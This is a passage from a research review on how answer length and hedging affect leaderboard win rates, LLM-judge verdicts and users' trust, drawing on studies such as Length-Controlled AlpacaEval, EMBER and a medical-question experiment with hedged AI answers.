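Developers also shape their models to do well on leaderboards, so a leaderboard that rewards length could discourage short answers even if a reward model didn't. On AlpacaEval, a language-model judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily length could change the results by telling models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline.

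| Model | Win rate when concise, standard, verbose | The same after length control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |

An instruction to be concise more than halved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers. To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

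$$\text{log-odds of winning} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the difference in strength between the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the second term, $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $\phi$ is the weight given to length. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts only a little more than a large one. The third term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction $x$. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

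After the correction for length, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The models that fell the most were open ones trained with RLHF. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still trailed its ordinary ones by 8 points. The correction may have been incomplete, or the concise answers may have left out something useful.

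Length control could also overstate the quality of a confidence-matched assistant. Suppose a model matches the baseline's length on half the questions and wins 60% of them. On the other half it is unsure, answers briefly and wins only 20%, purely because more of those answers are wrong. Its overall win rate is 40%. A regression with only the strength and length terms would attribute the whole drop to brevity and report a corrected win rate of 60%.

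Dubois and colleagues anticipated a deliberate version of this problem, in which a developer cuts answers short wherever the model does badly. When they did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but length control without a safeguard raised it to 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi$ brought this down to 12.2%. The difficulty term should also help when other models struggle with the same questions. Still, if an assistant shortens its doubtful answers, its length-controlled score might be too high, and its raw score might be too low because the answers are short.

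Chatbot Arena has a similar correction for human votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, added four features to its Bradley-Terry regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then normalised the result. Before normalisation, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. The difference in length between an answer of just "1879" and a paragraph would therefore count as extreme.

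Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. With length as the only style feature, its coefficient was 0.267. If normalising means scaling to a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56% of the time. Rankings moved as follows:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
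|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

For Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini, controlling for formatting alone changed their ranks more than controlling for length alone did. Long answers tend to have more formatting, so when the regression includes only one of the two, its estimated effect includes some of the other's. LMSYS also cautions that its analysis is observational. For example, a model that explains its reasoning may write longer and better answers, so controlling for length would remove some of the effect of real quality.

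Style control is still in use. Arena now runs the leaderboard, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that ordinary Bradley-Terry scores became the default for search in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in chat. This implies that style control was already the default for chat. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two more biases, one of them towards the answer on the left. Later, the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from the style-controlled data, and a maintainer updated the data. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard, which controlled for length, formatting and loading time in September 2025.

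There is less evidence on AlpacaEval's current use. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on combining improvements to DPO, used the benchmark and explained its length control, but the benchmark's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, is now far behind the strongest models.

Neither leaderboard's correction changes the votes. A reward model trained on raw Arena votes would still learn the preference for length that the published ranking corrects for.

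### How length affects users' confidence

People may favour longer answers partly because those answers seem more likely to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions.

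In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The other 179 read explanations that varied in both wording and length. The wording expressed one of three levels of confidence, "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the level of confidence, with no explanation, in about nine words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

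Participants were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. The data were 25 times as likely under the hypothesis that long explanations inspired more confidence than short ones as under the hypothesis of no difference. The evidence that short explanations inspired more confidence than none was even stronger. Longer explanations did not make the answers more accurate, because the model's answer to each question was the same at every length.

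The extra text also didn't help participants spot mistakes. The researchers measured discrimination, the probability that a participant rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant that matched its wording to its confidence. They kept only participants' estimates from cases where the two matched. With GPT-3.5, for example, these were cases that used "not sure" at a model confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" above 0.75.

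| Model | Participants' calibration error, default and matched wording | Participants' discrimination, default and matched wording | Discrimination of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264, 0.150 | 0.589, 0.694 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291, 0.225 | 0.602, 0.652 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165, 0.111 | 0.593, 0.689 | 0.781 |

Matched wording gave participants much of the information that the default explanations lacked. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which somewhat overstates the gains. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the default, with a calibration error of 0.203 and discrimination of 0.649. Results were similar for another 81 participants, who read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less certain.

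Each participant saw a mixture of styles, so none used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. People who used such an assistant for longer might learn to rely more on its hedges. Knowing when to doubt the model also didn't help participants choose better answers to the exam questions, because they rarely knew the subject. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Hedges would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer.

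The study measured confidence, not approval. The two may be linked, since Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF could make models overly convincing because raters like detailed explanations. Another explanation they offer is that once a model commits to an answer, it writes whatever text makes that answer seem likely.

Shorter answers lower readers' confidence. For an assistant that matches its style to its confidence, this is appropriate when the model is unsure, but readers may trust a short, firm answer to an easy question less than they should.

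### Short answers to easy and uncertain questions

A length coefficient averages over all kinds of questions, so it could show a preference for longer answers even if voters liked short answers to simple factual questions and disliked them for travel plans. Arena found that style has different effects in search and in chat, which shows that the average can mislead. A classroom test of shorter chatbot replies is therefore a useful complement to leaderboard votes.

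A long answer makes more claims, and more of them are likely to be wrong when the model is unsure than when the question is easy. Shortening the answer removes some of the errors a rater might have noticed, whereas hedging leaves them in and may draw attention to them.

Suppose each claim is right with probability $c$, a rater detects a share $q$ of errors, and mistakes are independent. The chance that the rater finds no error in an answer with $n$ claims is

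$$\left[1 - (1-c)\,q\right]^n$$

Suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if the rater finds no error and 0 otherwise. A short answer then loses 0.2 for being short, the same illustrative penalty we used earlier for a hedge. The table shows how the average reward changes when an answer goes from ten claims to two.

| Share of errors that raters detect | Each claim has a 95% chance of being right | Each claim has a 60% chance of being right |
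|---|---|---|
| None | -0.20 | -0.20 |
| 9% | -0.16 | +0.04 |
| 50% | -0.03 | +0.33 |

If raters detect no errors, shortening an answer loses the same amount of approval on every question. If they detect 9% of errors, roughly the rate for crowdworkers reading assertive text, shortening raises approval on the uncertain questions but not on the others. Preference training could then encourage an assistant to be brief when unsure, even though raters generally prefer longer answers.

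The calculation treats all claims alike, which unduly favours short answers. If the doubtful claim is the date the user asked for, the assistant can't leave it out without abstaining. A rater who can't check the date might also want the supporting detail, and so penalise a short answer more on a hard question than on an easy one. That would push training towards longer answers on hard questions.

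None of these experiments shortened answers only when the model's confidence was low, but Steyvers and colleagues' public data would allow a first test. They recorded the model's confidence on every question and varied the length of the explanations, but their simulation matched only the wording to the model's confidence. A similar rule could select long explanations when confidence is high and the nine-word versions when it is low, which would show whether length alone helps readers recognise doubtful answers. Researchers would need to collect new ratings to find out whether readers also approve of the shorter answers.

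## Language models as judges of hedged answers

Language-model judges score finished models for leaderboards like AlpacaEval, and they also label training data. Nectar and UltraFeedback, two of the 17 public datasets that Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected for *JudgeProfile*, use preference labels from AI. A judge's bias against hedges can therefore affect both an assistant's training and its benchmark scores.

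Language models judge answers in two formats. In single grading, the judge gives one answer a score or a verdict such as "correct". In paired comparison, it picks the better of two answers. A slight bias against hedges can affect paired comparison much more than single grading. If the judge only has to decide whether "I think it was 1879" is correct, the bias matters only when the judge is nearly undecided. If it has to choose between that answer and "It was 1879", the hedge is the only difference, so the same bias can decide every comparison, as it can with a trained reward model.

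### EMBER: grading one answer at a time

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested both formats in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, which introduced a benchmark called EMBER. For single grading, they took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot had given to factual questions and that people had marked right or wrong. GPT-4o then inserted a strengthener or a hedge into the answers without changing the claim, and the researchers corrected about 2% of the results by hand. They used the 20 most common phrases of each kind from Zhou and colleagues' counts, in proportion to how often models had produced them. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade, and replied only "Yes" or "No".

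The table gives the results for GPT-4's answers.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain, strengthener, hedge | Wrong answers rejected: plain, hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0%, 90.1%, 47.8% | 46.8%, 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8%, 94.4%, 91.8% | 67.9%, 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6%, 77.9%, 77.4% | 85.3%, 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7%, 91.4%, 88.5% | 86.5%, 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7%, 91.2%, 73.7% | 82.1%, 88.6% |

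Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that accepted more right answers when they were hedged. But their main table seems to swap this judge's figures for right and wrong answers. The separate results for the two question sets imply that hedging lowered the share of right answers it accepted from 91.7% to 88.5%, as shown here.

Larger judges were generally less sensitive to hedges, but GPT-4o lost 19 points on hedged right answers while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only 5. The penalty also depends on the answers being judged, since GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points on those from the Bing chatbot.

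The judges also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged. GPT-4o accepted 17.9% of plain wrong answers and 11.4% of hedged ones. If an assistant earned a reward of 1 whenever GPT-4o accepted its answer, a hedge would lower its expected reward by 0.19 on a right answer and 0.065 on a wrong one, so hedging would lower the reward most on questions the assistant is likely to get right. If the assistant began by hedging 30% of the time and $\beta$ was 0.1, training would reduce this to about 7% on questions it had a 90% chance of getting right, and to 13% on those it had a 30% chance of getting right. Training would therefore remove most hedges, but keep more of them on questions the assistant is likely to get wrong, where they are more useful.

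Some of EMBER's hedges do more than express doubt. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" (10.3% of the hedges) and "I don't know" (4.4%) resemble abstentions, and "seems unlikely" (6.7%) could reverse the claim. A judge might reasonably reject "I don't know, but it was 1879". These three phrases make up about a fifth of the hedges, close to the share of right answers that GPT-4o stopped accepting. However, Lee and colleagues don't give results for each phrase, so this may be a coincidence.

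Hedges made little difference to people who graded the same kind of answers. The researchers drew 100 items from the benchmark and gave the plain, strengthened and hedged versions to three groups of three people, who also saw the reference answers. The groups' accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on strengthened ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. GPT-4o's accuracy across the whole benchmark fell by about 10 points when the answers had hedges. With 300 judgments per group, the human test could have missed a drop of a few points, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's. Because these people were checking answers against a reference, we don't know which versions they would have preferred.

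### EMBER: choosing between a right and a wrong answer

Lee and colleagues used 823 instructions for paired comparison, such as one to convert 5 seconds to milliseconds. GPT-4o wrote a right and a wrong response to each, then added markers in every combination. The judges had no reference answer and couldn't declare a tie. Each judged every pair twice, once in each order.

| Judge | Chose the right response when both were plain | When only the right one had a hedge | When only the wrong one had a hedge |
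|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

When the right response was hedged, Llama 3 8B did slightly worse than chance. GPT-4o lost only 5 points, far fewer than when it graded GPT-4's answers one at a time. All five judges chose the hedged right response more often when the wrong one had a strengthener than when it was plain, so they too seemed to penalize markers of certainty, though less than hedges.

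Another test was closer to how developers compare models. Llama 3 70B judged responses from GPT-4o against those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both, one or neither could be right. GPT-4o's win rate was 58.6% with plain responses but 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its responses. If an assistant that matched its style to its confidence hedged a fifth of its answers, and these were otherwise typical, its win rate would be about 51%, and it would lose most of its lead over the weaker model.

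Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the bias by changing the prompt for Llama 3 70B. In one version they warned the judge that the markers "may be deceiving", and in another they asked it to reason before giving its verdict.

| Prompt | Points lost by hedging a right answer, single grading | Points lost by hedging the right response, paired comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| With a warning | 4.3 | 14.2 |
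| With reasoning | 13.6 | 7.7 |

The paper reports that both prompts made the judge more robust, but for hedged right answers this is true only in paired comparisons. Reasoning more than quadrupled the penalty in single grading, perhaps because it gave the judge more chances to treat the hedge as a flaw.

### A pilot result that did not last

A later study, *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026), found almost no penalty for hedging in single grading and a near-total one in paired comparison. Its benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 320 short factual questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Every question has a right and a wrong answer, each in a direct and a hedged version, for 5,120 items in all. Datta and Baitalik call the direct versions "assertive", but they are plain statements in the sense used here. The hedged versions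 begin with phrases such as "I think" or "probably". The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was always given a reference answer.

In the full benchmark, the judge accepted 99.84% of the direct right answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones. An earlier pilot with 80 items from five questions had seemed to confirm EMBER's result. In that pilot, the judge accepted 19 of 20 right answers (95%) when they were direct and 12 of 20 (60%) when they were hedged. When the researchers inspected the errors, they found unnatural or ambiguous Hindi sentences that the judge could plausibly have misread. Before the full benchmark, they rewrote the templates and added automatic checks for problems such as text in the wrong script.

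The repair may not explain the whole change, because the full benchmark also had many more questions. These were also easy to grade. The judge was right on 99.8% of all items, and seven of its ten errors came from a question whose "wrong" answer, Luna, is another name for the Moon. With so few borderline cases, a slight bias against hedges would have been unlikely to change a verdict.

The paired comparisons used the same answers. The judge had to choose the more correct one or declare a tie.

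| Pair | Chose the direct answer | Chose the hedged answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Direct answer wrong, hedged answer right | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never chose a wrong answer over a right one because of style. When both answers were right, it favored the more direct one, even though it could have declared a tie, as it usually did when both were wrong. Datta and Baitalik suggest that direct answers may win because they look more like the short reference answer. This could explain why the preference was much weaker between two wrong answers, since neither matched the reference. As in the reward-model tests, the judge may also have penalized the extra words in hedged answers rather than the doubt they expressed.

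These figures show how much the format matters. Suppose an assistant hedges on 100 answers, 60 of them right, and another assistant gives the same answers as plain statements. If GPT-4o-mini graded each answer on its own, the two assistants would score almost the same. If it compared the answers in pairs at the rates above, the hedging assistant would win about one comparison, tie 36 and lose 63, with nearly all the losses on answers it got right.

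### Why the two studies differ

The studies share a format and a conclusion less often than their headline results suggest, because they set their judges different tasks.

| | EMBER | PolyJudge-Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Five, including GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| Answers in single grading | Written by GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot | One-sentence templates |
| Hedges | 20 common phrases, some close to refusals | "I think", "probably" and equivalents |
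| Reference answer in paired comparison | No | Yes |
| Ties | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Correctness in the main paired test | One right, one wrong | Both right, both wrong, or one of each |

Both studies gave the judge a reference answer in single grading, so the reference can't explain why only EMBER found a large penalty. The wording of the hedges probably explains part of the difference, since the pilot showed how much awkward phrasing can matter. EMBER's answers were also harder to grade. One answer placed the link between jelly beans and Easter in the early 20th century, while the reference gave the 1930s. A hedge could change the verdict on a near match like this more easily than on an answer that repeats the reference. The studies also used different judges, and we can't separate these causes without testing GPT-4o-mini on EMBER or GPT-4o on the repaired templates.

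In paired comparisons, the reference answer probably matters more. GPT-4o-mini could check the answers against it, so it didn't have to rely on hedging as a clue to which was right. EMBER's judges had to work out the right response themselves. When they couldn't, they were like raters who can't check an answer, and they may have taken a hedge as a sign of error.

EMBER's main paired test is also weak evidence about ties, because one response was always wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, GPT-4o's fall from 93.3% to 88.3% implies that a hedge lowered the reward by about 0.6. A hedged answer would then beat an equally good plain one about 35% of the time, whereas it never did in Datta and Baitalik's test. But GPT-4o's average includes many pairs where the right choice was so obvious that no hedge could have changed it, so it probably understates the penalty in close cases. Llama 3 70B's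 results fit this explanation. Its implied penalty was 1.1 when one response was always wrong and about 1.6 in the comparison of two models, where both responses could be right.

A reference-guided judge would therefore do little harm to a hedging assistant when the competing answers are wrong. The risk is greater when a competing answer is the same correct answer without a hedge, or when the judge has no reference.

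### Longer answers and newer judges

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between formats with open-ended answers in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. They had another model rewrite the answer that a judge had ranked lower in each pair, giving it an authoritative tone without changing its facts, and the judge then evaluated the pair again. Averaged over four judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the new tone reversed 35.5% of verdicts when the judge compared the two answers directly, but only 9.0% when it scored each answer separately.

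In a second test, the judges had to assess only whether answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them. The judges declared ties in 2% to 7% of paired comparisons, but when they scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. Paired comparison thus led them to favor one answer when both met the criterion equally well.

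Tripathi and colleagues added confidence instead of doubt, so their experiment doesn't measure a penalty on hedges. Their result also seems to conflict with EMBER, in which strengtheners tended to count against an answer. The results may differ because the answers were rewritten in different ways. Recasting an answer in an expert's voice can make all of it sound more competent, while "very confidently" sounds odd when inserted into a sentence about milliseconds.

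Single grading can miss real differences in quality. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes a test in which practising attorneys judged answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three levels of quality. When the attorneys chose between pairs of answers, they recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, but when they scored answers on a rubric, or list of criteria, they barely recovered it. GPT-5.4 also agreed more closely with the attorneys' ordering when it compared pairs. However, the better answers were better in every respect, so a judge that relied on style could have done well too.

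Cao and colleagues asked 21 newer models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs and to say which answer had more of each of 87 traits. Counting only judgments that stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed, two judges who chose different winners still agreed 93% of the time on which answer hedged more, but only 63% of the time on which was better calibrated. So judges can usually spot a hedge, but they often disagree about whether the answer's confidence is justified.

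The researchers also estimated how much each trait contributed to each judge's overall choice. The weight on calibration varied between judges about five times as much as it would have if they all had the same priorities. GPT-4o-mini's preference was very consistent, but generalising from it to the judges of 2026 is still risky. A developer who changed judges could unintentionally change the reward for well-placed doubt.

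Developers give judges different instructions about how to treat uncertainty. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), which compares ways of answering questions about legal documents, gives its paired judge five criteria in order of importance. The fourth, honesty about uncertainty, ranks an answer that correctly flags missing context above one that confidently makes something up. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and refines rubrics for evaluation and training, has a step that looks for criteria rewarding "epistemic hedging". For example, it flags "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" and recommends checking whether the answer states the value and uses it consistently. This could stop a model from earning points through evasion, but it could also remove credit for telling the reader which values are assumed.

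An explicit rubric may at least make a judge more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges often apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, and that writing a rubric first substantially reduces this. A rubric for hedges would need to distinguish a warranted "probably" from a needless one. For a factual question, a judge could do that by comparing the hedge with a reference answer or with the assistant's internal confidence. But neither EMBER nor PolyJudge-Uncertain gave its judges a measure of that confidence.

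## What users report after reading hedged answers

Unlike raters and automated judges, users have to decide what to do with an answer, so a hedge can help them even if it makes the answer less pleasant to read. In experiments where people acted as users, the phrase "I'm not sure, but" made them less willing to rely on an assistant and somewhat better at catching its mistakes. Researchers have seldom asked whether people were satisfied with hedged answers.

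### Medical answers with and without a hedge

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative test, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. In September 2023 they had 404 people in the United States answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. Participants could look things up anywhere. Three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search assistant whose text came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing with minor edits. Four of its eight answers were wrong.

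One group saw only plain answers, which began with "Yes" or "No". In the other two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no clue to which answers were wrong. The experiment shows how people react to hedges, but not how much it would help them if the hedges marked the answers most likely to be wrong.

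| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges on half | Impersonal hedges on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1 to 5) | | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

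Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges made a significant difference on all four measures, while impersonal hedges made no significant difference on any. This is limited evidence that the two kinds of hedge have different effects, because they differed significantly from each other only in willingness to depend on the AI.

People without the AI did best, as expected when the AI was wrong half the time. On the questions it got wrong, participants who saw only plain answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who had no AI. Those who saw plain answers trusted the AI too much, so the drop in trust that hedges caused was an improvement. Ratings of the same answers would have shown the drop but not that it was an improvement.

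The researchers ran a randomised experiment and registered their main analyses in advance. They excluded 252 of 656 complete responses, mostly from people who gave the same answer to every task or failed an attention check, so the remaining participants may read more carefully than typical users do.

### When a hedge helps the reader

Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and plain answers within each group, separating the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants ended up with the correct answer.

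| Kind of hedge | AI right: plain, hedged | AI wrong: plain, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2%, 89.2% | 43.6%, 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8%, 83.1% | 32.8%, 48.0% |

A hedge helped people reject wrong answers and also led some to reject right ones. Whether it helps on balance depends on the chance $p$ that the AI is right. An impersonal hedge costs the reader 11.7 points of accuracy when the AI is right and gains 15.2 points when it is wrong, so it helps when

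$$15.2\,(1-p) > 11.7\,p$$

which holds for any $p$ below about 57%. For first-person hedges the limit is about 74%. These limits are rough, since this part of the analysis was exploratory and each figure has a wide margin of error. But they support hedging only where the model has real doubt, as confidence-matched style requires.

They also allow a comparison with hedging on everything. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It could hedge on none of them, on all of them, or on 25 doubtful ones of which 10 are right. If readers reacted to each answer as Kim and colleagues' participants did, they would end up with this many correct answers:

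| Kind of hedge | No answers hedged | All answers hedged | Only the 25 doubtful answers hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 82.5 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Impersonal | 82.4 | 76.1 | 83.5 |

Hedging only the doubtful answers comes out ahead by just one point, because about half of the readers who see a hedge on a wrong answer still accept the answer. Readers who learned that the hedges were well placed might respond to them more strongly.

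The two kinds of hedge may also work differently. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, about 11 points more than the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them warier of the others too. The impersonal group did no better on those questions than the no-hedge group, but its agreement with the AI fell by 13.8 points on hedged answers, compared with 6.1 points for the first-person group. Kim and colleagues did not test these contrasts.

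Participants' explanations fit this reading. When the researchers asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

"It's not clear" might therefore work better than "I'm not sure" for making readers doubt one answer without doubting the rest. But it isn't honest when only the model is unsure. Records plainly show that the Tay Bridge fell in 1879, so a model unsure of the date can say "I'm not sure" but can't truthfully say "It's not clear when the bridge collapsed".

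Participants also spent longer on questions with an impersonal hedge than on questions without one (2.23 minutes versus 1.84). With first-person hedges the difference was smaller and not significant, but participants said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the plain ones. Someone who wanted a quick answer might resent the extra work but still benefit from it.

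### Whether a hedging assistant seems less competent

Kim and colleagues found no significant change in "trust beliefs", an average of six ratings of the system's competence, honesty and good intentions. But the individual ratings, which they report in an appendix on a scale from 1 to 5, moved in different directions.

| Statement about the AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
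|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and effective in answering questions | 4.06 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| A capable and proficient information provider | 3.91 | 3.71 | 4.00 |
| Honest | 3.80 | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| Not truthful (reversed, so higher means more truthful) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 3.85 |

First-person hedges lowered both ratings of competence by about 0.2 points. The paper reports no tests for single statements, but its standard errors imply that either drop could be due to chance. Impersonal hedges raised the rating for truthfulness by 0.40 points, the largest gap in the table. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, though with so many comparisons, one was likely to stand out. Participants may therefore have thought an assistant that hedges slightly less competent, but they thought it no less honest.

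Hedging had a clearer effect on what people said they would do. First-person hedges lowered agreement with "I can always rely on AI system A to find information" from 3.46 to 2.97. The system was wrong half the time, so this drop is also an improvement in judgement, though a company that tracked whether customers planned to come back would still see it as a loss.

A small Danish student experiment found a larger effect on ratings of competence. Its 24 participants used a live chatbot to answer 20 yes-or-no trivia questions, and hidden instructions made the chatbot sound certain or uncertain and call itself "I" or "the system". Each participant answered five questions with each of the four combinations. On average, they rated the chatbot's competence at 3.40 out of 5 in both certain versions and 2.75 when it said "I" and sounded unsure. The uncertain chatbot scored higher for integrity when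 it called itself "I" (3.52) than when it called itself "the system" (3.03).

The gap in competence scores was nearly three times as large as in the medical experiment, likely for two reasons. The chatbot expressed doubt throughout a block of questions instead of on half of them. The experiment also compared hedges with phrases like "I am certain" instead of with plain statements, so part of the gap could come from participants liking strengtheners. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only 24 participants, recruited through the researchers' contacts. Its direction matches the first-person results of Kim and colleagues, and the integrity scores again suggest that a hedge can make an assistant look less able without making it look less honest.

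### Satisfaction and the amount of doubt

None of these ratings measures satisfaction, but Xu, Song and Lee measured it in an experiment published in 2025. They had 156 participants play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty and was either more or less accurate. Medium uncertainty produced higher trust, satisfaction and performance than low or high uncertainty.

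If that result holds for factual questions, an assistant that hedges moderately could satisfy users more than one that always sounds sure. But six groups of about 26 people are too small to measure a difference precisely. A guess in a word game is also openly a guess, so "could be" may sound natural there but evasive in an answer about a date. Finally, the experiment varied how much doubt the model expressed overall, whereas confidence-matched style would vary it from answer to answer.

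### Doubt shown as numbers or colours

Kellij and Kerstholt's *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* was the largest experiment and the least related to hedges. It tested 606 Dutch adults for TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Participants watched a video of just under two minutes in which a first responder questioned a chatbot about a burning building. Some learned nothing about the chatbot's reliability, and some learned that it was about 75% correct. Others learned this and also saw the chatbot's text in dark blue where it was about 75% certain and light blue where it was about 25% certain.

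Trust averaged about 4.95 out of 7 with no information, 4.7 with the general figure and 4.8 with the colours. Kellij and Kerstholt conclude that communicating uncertainty had no significant effect, but an inconsistency in their statistics makes this less certain. For trust alone they report an F of 3.14 with a p-value of 0.072, whereas with their sample that F corresponds to a p-value of about 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. One of the two numbers is probably a misprint, and the effect was very small either way. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence were also slightly lower with either kind of information, at about 3.57 out of 5 instead of 3.74, though they didn't test this difference.

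The design matters more here than the difference in sample size (606 versus 404). Participants in the larger study watched someone else's conversation, and only 51% of those given just the general figure remembered getting any information about reliability, compared with 62% of those shown the colours. A warning that about half of participants forgot within minutes can't have changed their trust much. The chatbot's answers also contained no hedges, so the experiment doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues.

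Showing doubt in more detail can increase reliance on the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) modelled their experiment on the medical one, with 192 participants, eight questions and four wrong answers. The answers came either with no information about uncertainty or with one of three displays: a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a number for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. The shading made participants agree with the AI more often. The bar and the diagram lowered participants' confidence in their own final answers without raising agreement, and the diagram also made them check outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

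Perhaps participants took the unshaded words as verified, or felt that a detailed diagram made checking unnecessary. The figures also came from a model that was often overconfident when it was wrong, so they were of limited use in finding its mistakes. Similarly, if an assistant hedges a single date in a long answer, readers might take every unhedged sentence as certain, much as players of the trivia game relied on plain statements almost as readily as on strengtheners.

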